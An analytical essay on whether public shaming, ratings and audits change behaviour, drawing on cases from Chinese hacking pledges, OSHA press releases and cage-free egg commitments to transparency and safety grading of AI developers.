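In May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel, to steal commercial secrets. The officers were unlikely to stand trial, so the indictment worked mainly as a public accusation. It named the officers, their unit and their victims, and the FBI put the officers' photographs on wanted posters. China denied the charges and suspended its part in a joint working group on cyber security.

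For more than a year the Chinese government offered no public concession. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets. In late August, weeks before President Xi Jinping's state visit, newspapers reported that Obama's administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese firms. China sent a senior security official to Washington for urgent talks. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The pledge did not cover spying on governments.

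The timing suggests that China made the promise because of the threat of sanctions. Xi could avoid both the sanctions and an embarrassing visit by agreeing to a rule that China could describe as mutual. But the earlier publicity probably made the threat more effective. The indictment showed that American investigators could trace an attack to named individuals, which made it harder for China to rely on denial. It also distinguished stealing for companies from ordinary espionage, and the pledge made the same distinction.

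There is better evidence that publicity affected the hacking itself. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China, and counted about 60 network break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began around the middle of 2014, after the indictment but more than a year before the pledge. But Xi was also reorganising the army and punishing corruption then, and may have wanted to stop officers from hacking for private profit. FireEye may also have missed more of the later break-ins, because hackers who knew investigators were watching them had reason to become more careful.

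The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement. The next month the Department of Justice charged two more Chinese hackers, this time linked to the civilian intelligence service, over a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Britain, Australia, Japan and other allies joined the criticism, and China again denied the accusations. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so China had less to lose by breaking its promise. But the tariffs can't explain all of the hacking, because some of it happened before they were imposed.

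## How do companies respond when their conduct is publicised?

Researchers can observe companies more closely than they can observe governments. There are far more companies, and in some industries inspectors record how companies behave whether or not anyone is criticising them.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The strongest evidence comes from OSHA's press releases about unsafe American workplaces. The agency sent them to local newspapers and trade publications, so employers in the same area and industry were most likely to read them. Johnson compared later inspection results near firms fined just above the cutoff for a press release ($40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region) with results near firms fined just below it. OSHA never announced the cutoff. If employers had known it, some might have bargained their fines down to stay below it, and the two groups of firms would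 no longer have been alike.

OSHA's offices did not strictly follow the rule of issuing press releases for fines above a cutoff. In Johnson's 2017 draft, a fine just above the cutoff was only 26 percentage points more likely to get a press release than one just below it. Fines just above the cutoff led to 0.45 fewer violations per later inspection at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. Since only about a quarter of these fines produced an extra release, each release led to about 1.73 fewer violations (0.45/0.26). Workplaces near firms just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so a release reduced violations by 73%.

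That is a very large effect, but Johnson's checks support it. Johnson found no drop at false cutoffs and no change at workplaces in other industries. Before 2009, only two of OSHA's regions used the $40,000 cutoff, and a fine above it affected the neighbours only in those two regions. The improvement lasted for at least three years.

The effect was weaker farther away. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) gives a fall of about 36% within 10 kilometres and about 30% within 50. But the wider area contains many more workplaces, which is how Johnson arrived at the study's best-known figure, that one press release achieves as much as 210 inspections. Johnson explained the calculation to the magazine *Safety+Health*. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspected about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations fell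 by about 30%. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. With these rounded figures, the release did as much as

311 × 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 194 inspections,

which is close to the published number. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres and put the figure at 40 or more, so the result depends heavily on how large an area one counts.

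Serious accidents also fell, though the estimate in the draft is too large to take literally. A fine above the cutoff reduced the number of inspections triggered by a death or several hospitalisations by 0.13 over three years, from about 0.28 per group of workplaces. If a quarter of these fines produced an extra press release, each release would have prevented about 0.5 accidents, which is more than the 0.28 that would otherwise have happened. Accidents this serious are rare, so chance could easily have inflated the estimate.

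Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid trouble with workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions. Employers improved only where unions were strong, and Johnson later reported that the effect was also larger in areas with robust local newspapers, where workers were more likely to hear the news. The union evidence isn't conclusive, because areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways. But a general fear of OSHA inspectors seems less likely to explain the improvement, since it should have affected employers everywhere. And if press releases had mainly shown employers what inspectors were looking for, the kinds of violation they described should have fallen most, but other kinds fell at least as much.

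The firms that OSHA named seemed to improve a lot as well, but there is less evidence about them. The sample was small, and Johnson calls the result suggestive. Such firms could lose customers. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations, according to Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy. Company lawyers also told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine.

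Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, told *Safety+Health* that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. The comparison around the cutoff largely addresses this objection. Foulke also complained that a firm with a hundred minor violations could escape publicity while a firm with one large fine could not. Johnson measured how employers reacted to the releases, not whether OSHA named the most dangerous firms, so the results don't address this complaint. The first Trump administration ended the policy.

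### When improvement is cheap, and when it isn't

OSHA named only bad performers, whereas KLD Research & Analytics, which rated companies for socially minded investors, graded good and bad ones alike. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined firms that KLD rated for the first time and found that those with poor ratings improved their environmental performance more than other firms. *Shamed and Able*, an earlier version of the paper covering more than 650 American firms, found the greatest improvement among poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply. Boston College's summary of the research, which has the same title as the 2010 paper, also lists firms in highly regulated industries among those more likely to improve, perhaps because cutting pollution spares them trouble with regulators as well.

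KLD's expansion avoids one kind of selection bias, because firms were not added to the ratings for behaving badly. But the poorly rated firms still earned their ratings through their own records, so regression to the mean could explain part of their improvement, though it doesn't easily explain why firms with cheap ways to improve did so the most.

Favourable ratings may have the opposite effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes research on some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which firms with favourable ratings let their performance slip. This decline could explain some of the gap between poorly and well rated firms, but not all of it, because according to Chicago Booth the poorly rated firms also cut toxic emissions more than unrated firms did. As with the press releases, part of the benefit came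 from companies that nobody had criticised. The Chicago Booth article also reports research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, who found that rated firms reduced emissions further when KLD also rated their peers, and that even unrated firms could be affected.

Companies sometimes also make expensive changes, as they did during the 1990s campaigns against Indonesian sweatshops. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or industries before and after the campaigns began. The campaigns substantially raised real wages at the targeted firms. Those firms' profits and investment fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but the campaigns had no significant effect on overall employment.

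Indonesia was raising its minimum wage during the anti-sweatshop campaigns, which makes it harder to estimate what the campaigns achieved. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) reports that unskilled workers' real wages rose 50% in targeted plants, but that figure combines the effects of the campaigns and the minimum wage. The higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment, but the campaigns did not, because hiring at surviving plants offset the jobs lost when targeted plants closed.

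Employment held steady partly through luck. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the conditions of workers?*, point out that demand for clothing, textiles and footwear was growing, so firms could pay more and still hire. The same campaign might have led to job losses in a shrinking industry. Stable employment also hides individual losses, because a worker whose plant closed did not necessarily get one of the new jobs.

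### Good works after a boycott

A company can respond to criticism with a real concession, such as higher wages, but it can also publicise unrelated good works. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 calls between 1990 and 2005 to boycott companies listed on the US stock market. They counted each company's press releases about its good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts. The average rose from 2.4 in the six months before the boycott to 3.4 in the six months after. At 221 similar companies that were not facing a new boycott, it fell from 2.6 to 2.4. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott.

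Boycotted companies announced more good works when they had more to fear. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of these announcements. Companies in the top third of *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies had a rate 30% higher than those in the middle third. But admired companies that had already publicised many good works reacted less, perhaps because their managers thought their reputations were safe.

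The announcements became more frequent, but they were no more likely than before to include a donation, and the donations were no larger. This looks like symbolic compliance, though some of these companies may also have met the boycotters' demands. McDonnell and King did not measure concessions in this study, but they cite earlier research by King in which boycotts won more concessions when they received more press coverage. So the same publicity may produce real changes at some companies and distractions at others, or both at one company.

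To tell image repair from changed practice, a researcher has to measure the conduct that critics complained about. McDonnell and King describe a boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna over fishing equipment that killed dolphins. A gift to an aquarium would have been image repair. A researcher could check whether fishing had changed by counting the dolphins killed per tonne of tuna, preferably with observers on the boats, because Heinz would have had reason to report a low number. A comparison with other fleets would show whether deaths were falling anyway.

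The researcher would also need to follow the boats that Heinz stopped using. If those boats sold their tuna to another brand, Heinz would have changed its practice without saving any dolphins. The researcher should keep counting after newspapers lose interest, because going back to the old methods is less risky then.

Johnson's results meet most of these requirements, because government inspectors recorded the violations and many of the inspections were planned in advance. Researchers who rely on companies' own documents, as many who grade AI developers must, have weaker evidence.

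### The campaign for cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups ask food companies to promise that they will buy only cage-free eggs by a fixed date. Many companies made this promise in the mid-2010s, with a deadline of 2025. A company's progress is unusually easy for outsiders to check because the company can report the percentage of its eggs that are cage-free.

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, tracks the promises and publicises the results. In October 2025 it sorted companies into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs" (The Humane League, *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report*, 2025). The Humane League, an American group, has since gone further and publicised a "Hall of Shame". It also tries to show shoppers which little-known companies own the brands they buy. Its *These Household Brands Broke Their Word* (2026) names Tastykake, a cake brand owned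 by the less familiar Flowers Foods, and invites customers to write to the company's decision-makers.

Most companies have kept their cage-free promises, at least by the campaigners' count. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports the alliance's figures from August 2025, which cover 1,147 companies. Companies had met 92% of the promises due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. According to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), 48% of American laying hens now live outside cages, compared with 10% a decade ago.

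The 92% fulfilment rate counts every company equally, whatever its size. Suppose nine cafés that each buy 1,000 eggs a week keep their promises, while a supermarket that buys 91,000 does not. The fulfilment rate is 90%, but the kept promises cover only 9% of the eggs. The 92% figure also excludes promises due in 2025, including those of several very large buyers. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, a major American supermarket chain, missed its 2025 deadline.

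It is also hard to know how much of the change the campaigners caused. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that laws could explain some of it. Ten American states have banned cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, although it still allows larger ones. Some companies therefore had to change whether or not they had promised to. Campaigners may also have started with the easiest targets, a choice that economists have modelled.

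### How companies went back on their promises

Campaign successes can be short-lived. Campaigners praised Unilever in August 2025, according to Food Processing, but by September 2026 The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* listed it among six global brands that were "walking away" from their promises. Unilever had met its target in Europe and North America but said it would no longer aim for 100% worldwide.

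LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release about a protest by advocates in Bangkok, names ten international companies that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025. By early November 2026, none had confirmed doing so in Asia. Three publish figures that show how far they fell short.

| Company | What it measures | Western markets | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilever | Cage-free share of eggs | 100% in Europe and North America | 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) |
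| IHG | Hotels in line with its promise | 99.2% in the US | 0% in Greater China |
| Marriott | Cage-free share of egg spending at hotels it manages | 90.8% in the US | 59.1% in Greater China |

IHG's American figure overstates its progress, because it includes hotels that serve no eggs. Some of the missed targets are also outside Asia. Grupo Bimbo, a Mexican baking company, had reached only 46% in North America by 2025.

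Companies retreated on cage-free eggs in different ways. Kraft Heinz issued a policy in September 2026 that covers only North America and Europe. Sodexo, a catering company, gave itself until as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing. Land O'Lakes, HP Hood and Flowers Foods are among those that removed their policies and stopped reporting, according to *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026).

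A company can also keep its promise partly by buying credits instead of cage-free eggs. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) congratulated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and railway stations, on reaching 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia, only 62% of its supply was physically cage-free, and it made up the rest with egg credits. A credit pays a farmer for producing cage-free eggs, which the farmer then sells to someone else as ordinary eggs. Hens benefit as much as if Lagardère had bought the eggs when the payment persuades the farmer to get rid of cages, but they don't benefit if the farm had no cages anyway.

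In the statements that advocates quote, companies blame cost, supply and logistics, and none defends cages. Governments often respond with angry defiance, but a company would have little to gain from that because 85% of American adults find cages unacceptable, according to the Humane League. Quietly dropping a promise is safer, especially if it is ten years old and customers have forgotten it.

Tracking companies could encourage them to retreat quietly, because it embarrasses those that publish their figures. IHG's 0% in China is public because IHG reported it, while Inspire Brands, the owner of Dunkin', has published no figure for Asia. The Humane League partly deals with this by treating failure to report as an offence in itself.

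### What separated changed conduct from empty promises?

Unilever made the same promise on cage-free eggs and faced the same critics everywhere, but it kept the promise only in the West. Cage-free eggs are easier to find there, and some Western governments have restricted cages. Because these advantages occur together, it is impossible to tell from Unilever's figures which mattered more.

Cost was probably part of the reason. Kraft Heinz says it will watch the "availability and affordability" of cage-free eggs in its other markets. But Hilton reports that its managed hotels buy only cage-free eggs in the Philippines and more than 95% cage-free in Malaysia and Thailand. Accor reports that 91% of its South Korean hotels offer only cage-free eggs. So a shortage of supply does not make the promise impossible to keep, although a hotel may find enough eggs more easily than a large mayonnaise manufacturer.

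A clear demand made it easier to catch companies that broke their promises, but did not stop companies from redefining what they had promised. Aramark, another caterer, left out eggs used as ingredients. Unilever and Kraft Heinz promised to change everywhere but now emphasise their "biggest markets". A promise to test AI models "thoroughly" is much vaguer than a promise about eggs, so an AI developer could redefine it far more easily.

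Hershey, Danone and Campbell's kept their promises but Land O'Lakes, also a household name, did not, so being well known to consumers did not ensure that a company would follow through. In Johnson's study, workers were the audience that mattered, and publicity had no detectable effect where they had little bargaining power. The audience with the most influence over a company may therefore be its staff or a large customer such as Starbucks, even when a campaign is addressed to shoppers.

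Most of the companies that clearly changed were also under government pressure. OSHA could inspect and fine employers, polluters in highly regulated industries were more likely to improve after a poor rating, and several American states restricted cages. It is therefore hard to tell what critics could achieve alone. The Indonesian evidence is the most encouraging for them, because Harrison and Scorse tried to separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the minimum wage and found that the campaigns also raised pay. However, the critics there were asking for higher pay in a growing industry that could afford it.

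## Do AI developers improve when they are audited or graded in public?

Outside AI, companies with poor public ratings improved most where improvement was cheap. Since 2018, researchers and campaigners have tried to put similar pressure on AI developers by testing their products, scoring what they disclose and grading their safety practices. Only one of these efforts compared criticised companies with uncriticised ones, and it dealt with face analysis software.

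### Errors in face analysis

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three systems, sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They reported in *Gender Shades* (2018) that the systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and by August 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. None had started above 34.7%, so all three must have ended at 17% or lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did worse.

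| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (named in 2018) | Up to 34.7% | 17% or lower |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% |

Progress across the industry probably doesn't explain the improvement. If better methods had spread to everyone, Amazon and Kairos should have had low error rates too, and they did not. Regression to the mean is not a serious worry either, because Buolamwini and Gebru named every company they tested, not just the worst performers.

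The weakness is that nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. If Amazon's error rate had fallen from 45% to 31% over the same months, much of the improvement at the named companies might have happened without any criticism. The study also covered only five companies, and the named ones may have had more money or staff to spend on the problem. The audit also gave each named company a measurement of its own product, so the study can't separate the effect of embarrassment from the effect of that information.

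Companies might also have improved their results on the test without improving the product much. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) raises the possibility that developers trained later systems on the audit's photographs. But Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, used photographs of 80 celebrities instead and still found a difference between audited and unaudited companies. In October 2019, the gap in gender classification accuracy between the groups each company classified best and worst was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 0.5 at Amazon, which the follow-up had by then named, and 19.1 at Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited.

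Amazon's case also shows why a target's statements can mislead. In April 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (O'Brien, 2019) reported on a public dispute between Buolamwini and the company. Amazon would have seemed defiant to someone who looked only at the dispute, but it released a new version after the audit, and by October its gap on gender was tiny.

The improvement did not extend to other tasks. When the same systems guessed people's ages, the gap between the best and worst groups was about 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon, compared with 11 at Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the task that auditors test.

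The audit may have had wider effects too. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US government's standards institute had tested face recognition for years but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after Buolamwini and Gebru's work. *Two-Face* (2021) credits such audits with IBM's 2020 decision to stop developing facial recognition. IBM made that decision amid mass protests over racism in American policing, so the audits were at most one influence.

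Buolamwini and Gebru asked for something companies already had good reason to want, because software that makes fewer errors is easier to sell. Developers have less to gain from revealing how they build their models or delaying a release.

### Three editions of a transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tests how companies respond to a demand that is harder to meet. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Index in October 2023. They give a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, such as the computing power it used for training. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, one of the Index's creators hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to disclose more.

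*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that average scores rose in 2024 and then fell. Only six companies appear in all three editions of the index.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
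| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 developers to submit reports, which could include facts the companies had never published, and 14 submitted one, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). On average, each of these companies released new information on about 17 of the 100 points.

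The companies did disclose information, but they may have done so because the researchers asked, not because a low score had embarrassed them. Several earned points easily by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data. Others disclosed something more valuable, revealing for the first time how much computing power they had used.

The 2025 edition was harder. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 criteria and altered another 36. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained the model to have. A company that published the same facts in both years could therefore lose points.

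The group of companies being scored changed as well. Only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted in 2025 submitted reports. One that declined thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a business that sells to other businesses, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers used public information to score six more companies, including xAI, which received 14 points. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't, partly because they could add facts that outsiders couldn't find.

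These changes exaggerate the fall in the overall average, from 58 to 41. Among the nine companies that appear in both editions, the average fell by only about 6 points, from 55 to 49. Even that fall might come from the stricter criteria.

Some companies became more secretive, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but disclosed no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped stating the size of its training data, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes frontier developers as "disclosing less".

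Wan and colleagues report that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to hide what they trained on, and that details about computing power could help rivals. On 27 of the 100 points, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 table. The researchers think that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

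By contrast, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72. Both mainly sell to other businesses, as does AI21 Labs, which came third. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason than an ordinary user to ask how the model was made. These customers may have influenced IBM more than the score did. But almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the researchers' sample answers, so the Index at least affected how IBM presented its information.

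The Index's influence is easiest to see within a single edition. In 2025 the Index sent each company its draft score and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of about 19 items, and final scores were about 10 points higher than the drafts. Some of that increase came from correcting the Index's mistakes rather than from new disclosure.

### Promises to the White House

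Fifteen AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these promises. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

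The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average for this commitment was 17% (8 of 48 possible points), and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure public evidence of compliance, which can differ a great deal from actual compliance. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well but keeps its methods secret gets the same zero as one that leaves its weights unprotected. Some of the companies barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Apple also had only about five months to act on its promises.

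A score can also make a company look better than it is. Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran programmes that paid outsiders to report flaws. This technically met their promise, but the programmes excluded important problems such as tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The commitment was worded loosely enough to allow this. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them.

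The study can't show whether grading changes conduct, because it graded companies only once. Even before 2023, OpenAI might have been doing most of what it promised. To find an effect, researchers would need to score the companies again on the same 30 criteria and compare them with similar companies that nobody had graded.

The 2025 Transparency Index provides a rough follow-up on the weakest commitment, protecting model weights. By then, 8 of 13 companies described how they protected their weights, and Wan and colleagues say the Index prompted some of them to do so. This is fairly good evidence that graders can get companies to disclose information about safety, but weaker evidence that security improved, since a company can describe its precautions without strengthening them. IBM, for example, scored zero in the White House study and later earned the Index's point for describing its protections,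 but it had little to protect because anyone can download the weights of its flagship model.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has graded developers' safety practices since 2024. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody", according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But a summary of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The index also gives failing grades and lists what each company should change, so it is hard to distinguish from shaming.

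For the fourth edition, in July 2026, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

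| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

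A small difference in score can change a company's letter grade. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a D+ at 1.3, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Meta cleared the threshold for a D+ by 0.02. The institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition, which makes its grades easier to compare over time than the Transparency Index's scores. But it added indicators on serious incidents and military work, and the panel gained a new member, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct did not.

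Over a longer period, the leading companies' grades have risen. In 2024 Anthropic received a C, Meta an F, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ or lower. The rise is hard to attribute to the grading. For instance, the Future of Life Institute praises Meta for a more detailed safety framework, but notes that Meta and four other developers published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. In listing each company's progress, the institute does not attribute any of the changes to the grades.

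Grading also did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening or abandoning promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers criticised this strongly, but Anthropic kept its C+ and Meta's grade rose. An overall grade combines so many things that a company can withdraw a major promise without its grade falling.

Tegmark's main evidence of influence is that more companies now answer the survey. In July 2025, only three of seven companies replied (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai), according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Five of eight replied that December, which Cumming (2025) called "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. In July 2026, five of nine replied. These included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had ignored the survey a year earlier, but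 for the first time xAI did not reply.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Tegmark says that the survey is affecting companies' internal discussions and that taking part "shows that they care". The survey may be affecting those discussions, but Tegmark doesn't name a company or a decision. Companies may also take part to improve their grades, since the institute gives credit for replying and this is one of the easiest ways to earn it. The answers are still useful because they cover matters that companies often keep private, such as how they treat whistleblowers.

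xAI's silence is open to more than one reading. It may have lost points by not answering, or it may have seen little benefit in helping critics who had given it a D.

### Are the graders fair?

Companies can dismiss a grade more easily if they think the graders are biased. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer could oppose such a ban and still test its models carefully, so the indicator partly measures agreement with campaigners. However, one indicator can't account for an F.

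The institute says it chose reviewers with expertise and no conflicts of interest. But it lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel broadly agreed on a grade or one severe reviewer pulled it down.

A strict panel would lower everyone's grades but might not change the ranking. Mistral, which came last, objects to the ranking itself. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises developers that let others download and adapt their models, because the businesses using those models add their own safety controls.

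Mistral's objection is fair for some of the criteria. One indicator rewards developers for preventing users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But a developer can release open models and still publish a full safety framework, which the institute's reviewers also wanted. Mistral also argued that open models allow independent scrutiny. Yet the flagship model that Wan and colleagues assessed in 2025 was closed, and Mistral earned none of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind it.

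The Transparency Index has faced questions about its own independence. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the results came out. The team says it had already finalized the scores and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's work.

Another problem is that both indexes depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company can also use a good result to distract from other faults. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's testing method while facing legal action over how it had collected images of people's faces.

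They argue that outside audits need independent auditors, clear standards, published results and access to the system. Buolamwini and Gebru had enough access without anyone's permission because they could run photographs through the commercial systems and count the errors. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, but they can't know whether its developer skipped an internal safety test or overruled its safety staff unless the company or an employee tells them.

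## What did AI developers do when criticised over particular decisions?

Until 2024, OpenAI used contracts that silenced former staff, which shielded it from some of its best-informed critics. The dispute over these contracts is the clearest case of an AI developer giving way to public criticism.

### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth.

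OpenAI was already under pressure that week. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling superintelligent AI, had just resigned, and Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Piper's article almost at once. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and Altman's signature. About a week after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and could criticise the company, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

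Criticism probably led OpenAI to drop the terms, since it did so within days of the publicity and no court or regulator had publicly challenged them. OpenAI also lost little by dropping them, because it said it had never used the power they gave it. Keeping them would have angered current staff, who had their own equity at stake.

The change seems to have lasted. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring plans, a step that would have been risky under the old terms.

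### Late safety reports at Google and xAI

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety report that usually accompanies a release. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google and other developers had voluntarily committed to test their models for severe risks and to be open about how they did so. When journalists asked about the missing report, Google said the release was experimental and documentation would follow. It published a short report 22 days after the release.

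In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public could use it, and to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The letter can't have caused Google to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out four months earlier. Earlier criticism may have led Google to publish the report sooner, but Google had already said it would release one.

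Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025 with a safety report. That was an improvement, but it came after European rules on general-purpose AI had begun to apply in August, and when a Californian law on safety frameworks was about to take effect. Gallagher describes a similar dispute in February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks whether developers keep their safety promises.

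Google had updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the older evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the public had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro for seven days before Google announced it. If so, that week would have been a clear breach under the parliamentarians' definition of deployment.

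xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no safety report at all when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. The same week, its Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the missing report, and one of them called the release "reckless". They worked for xAI's rivals, which gave xAI an easy way to question their motives, but they were asking for something that their own employers usually published.

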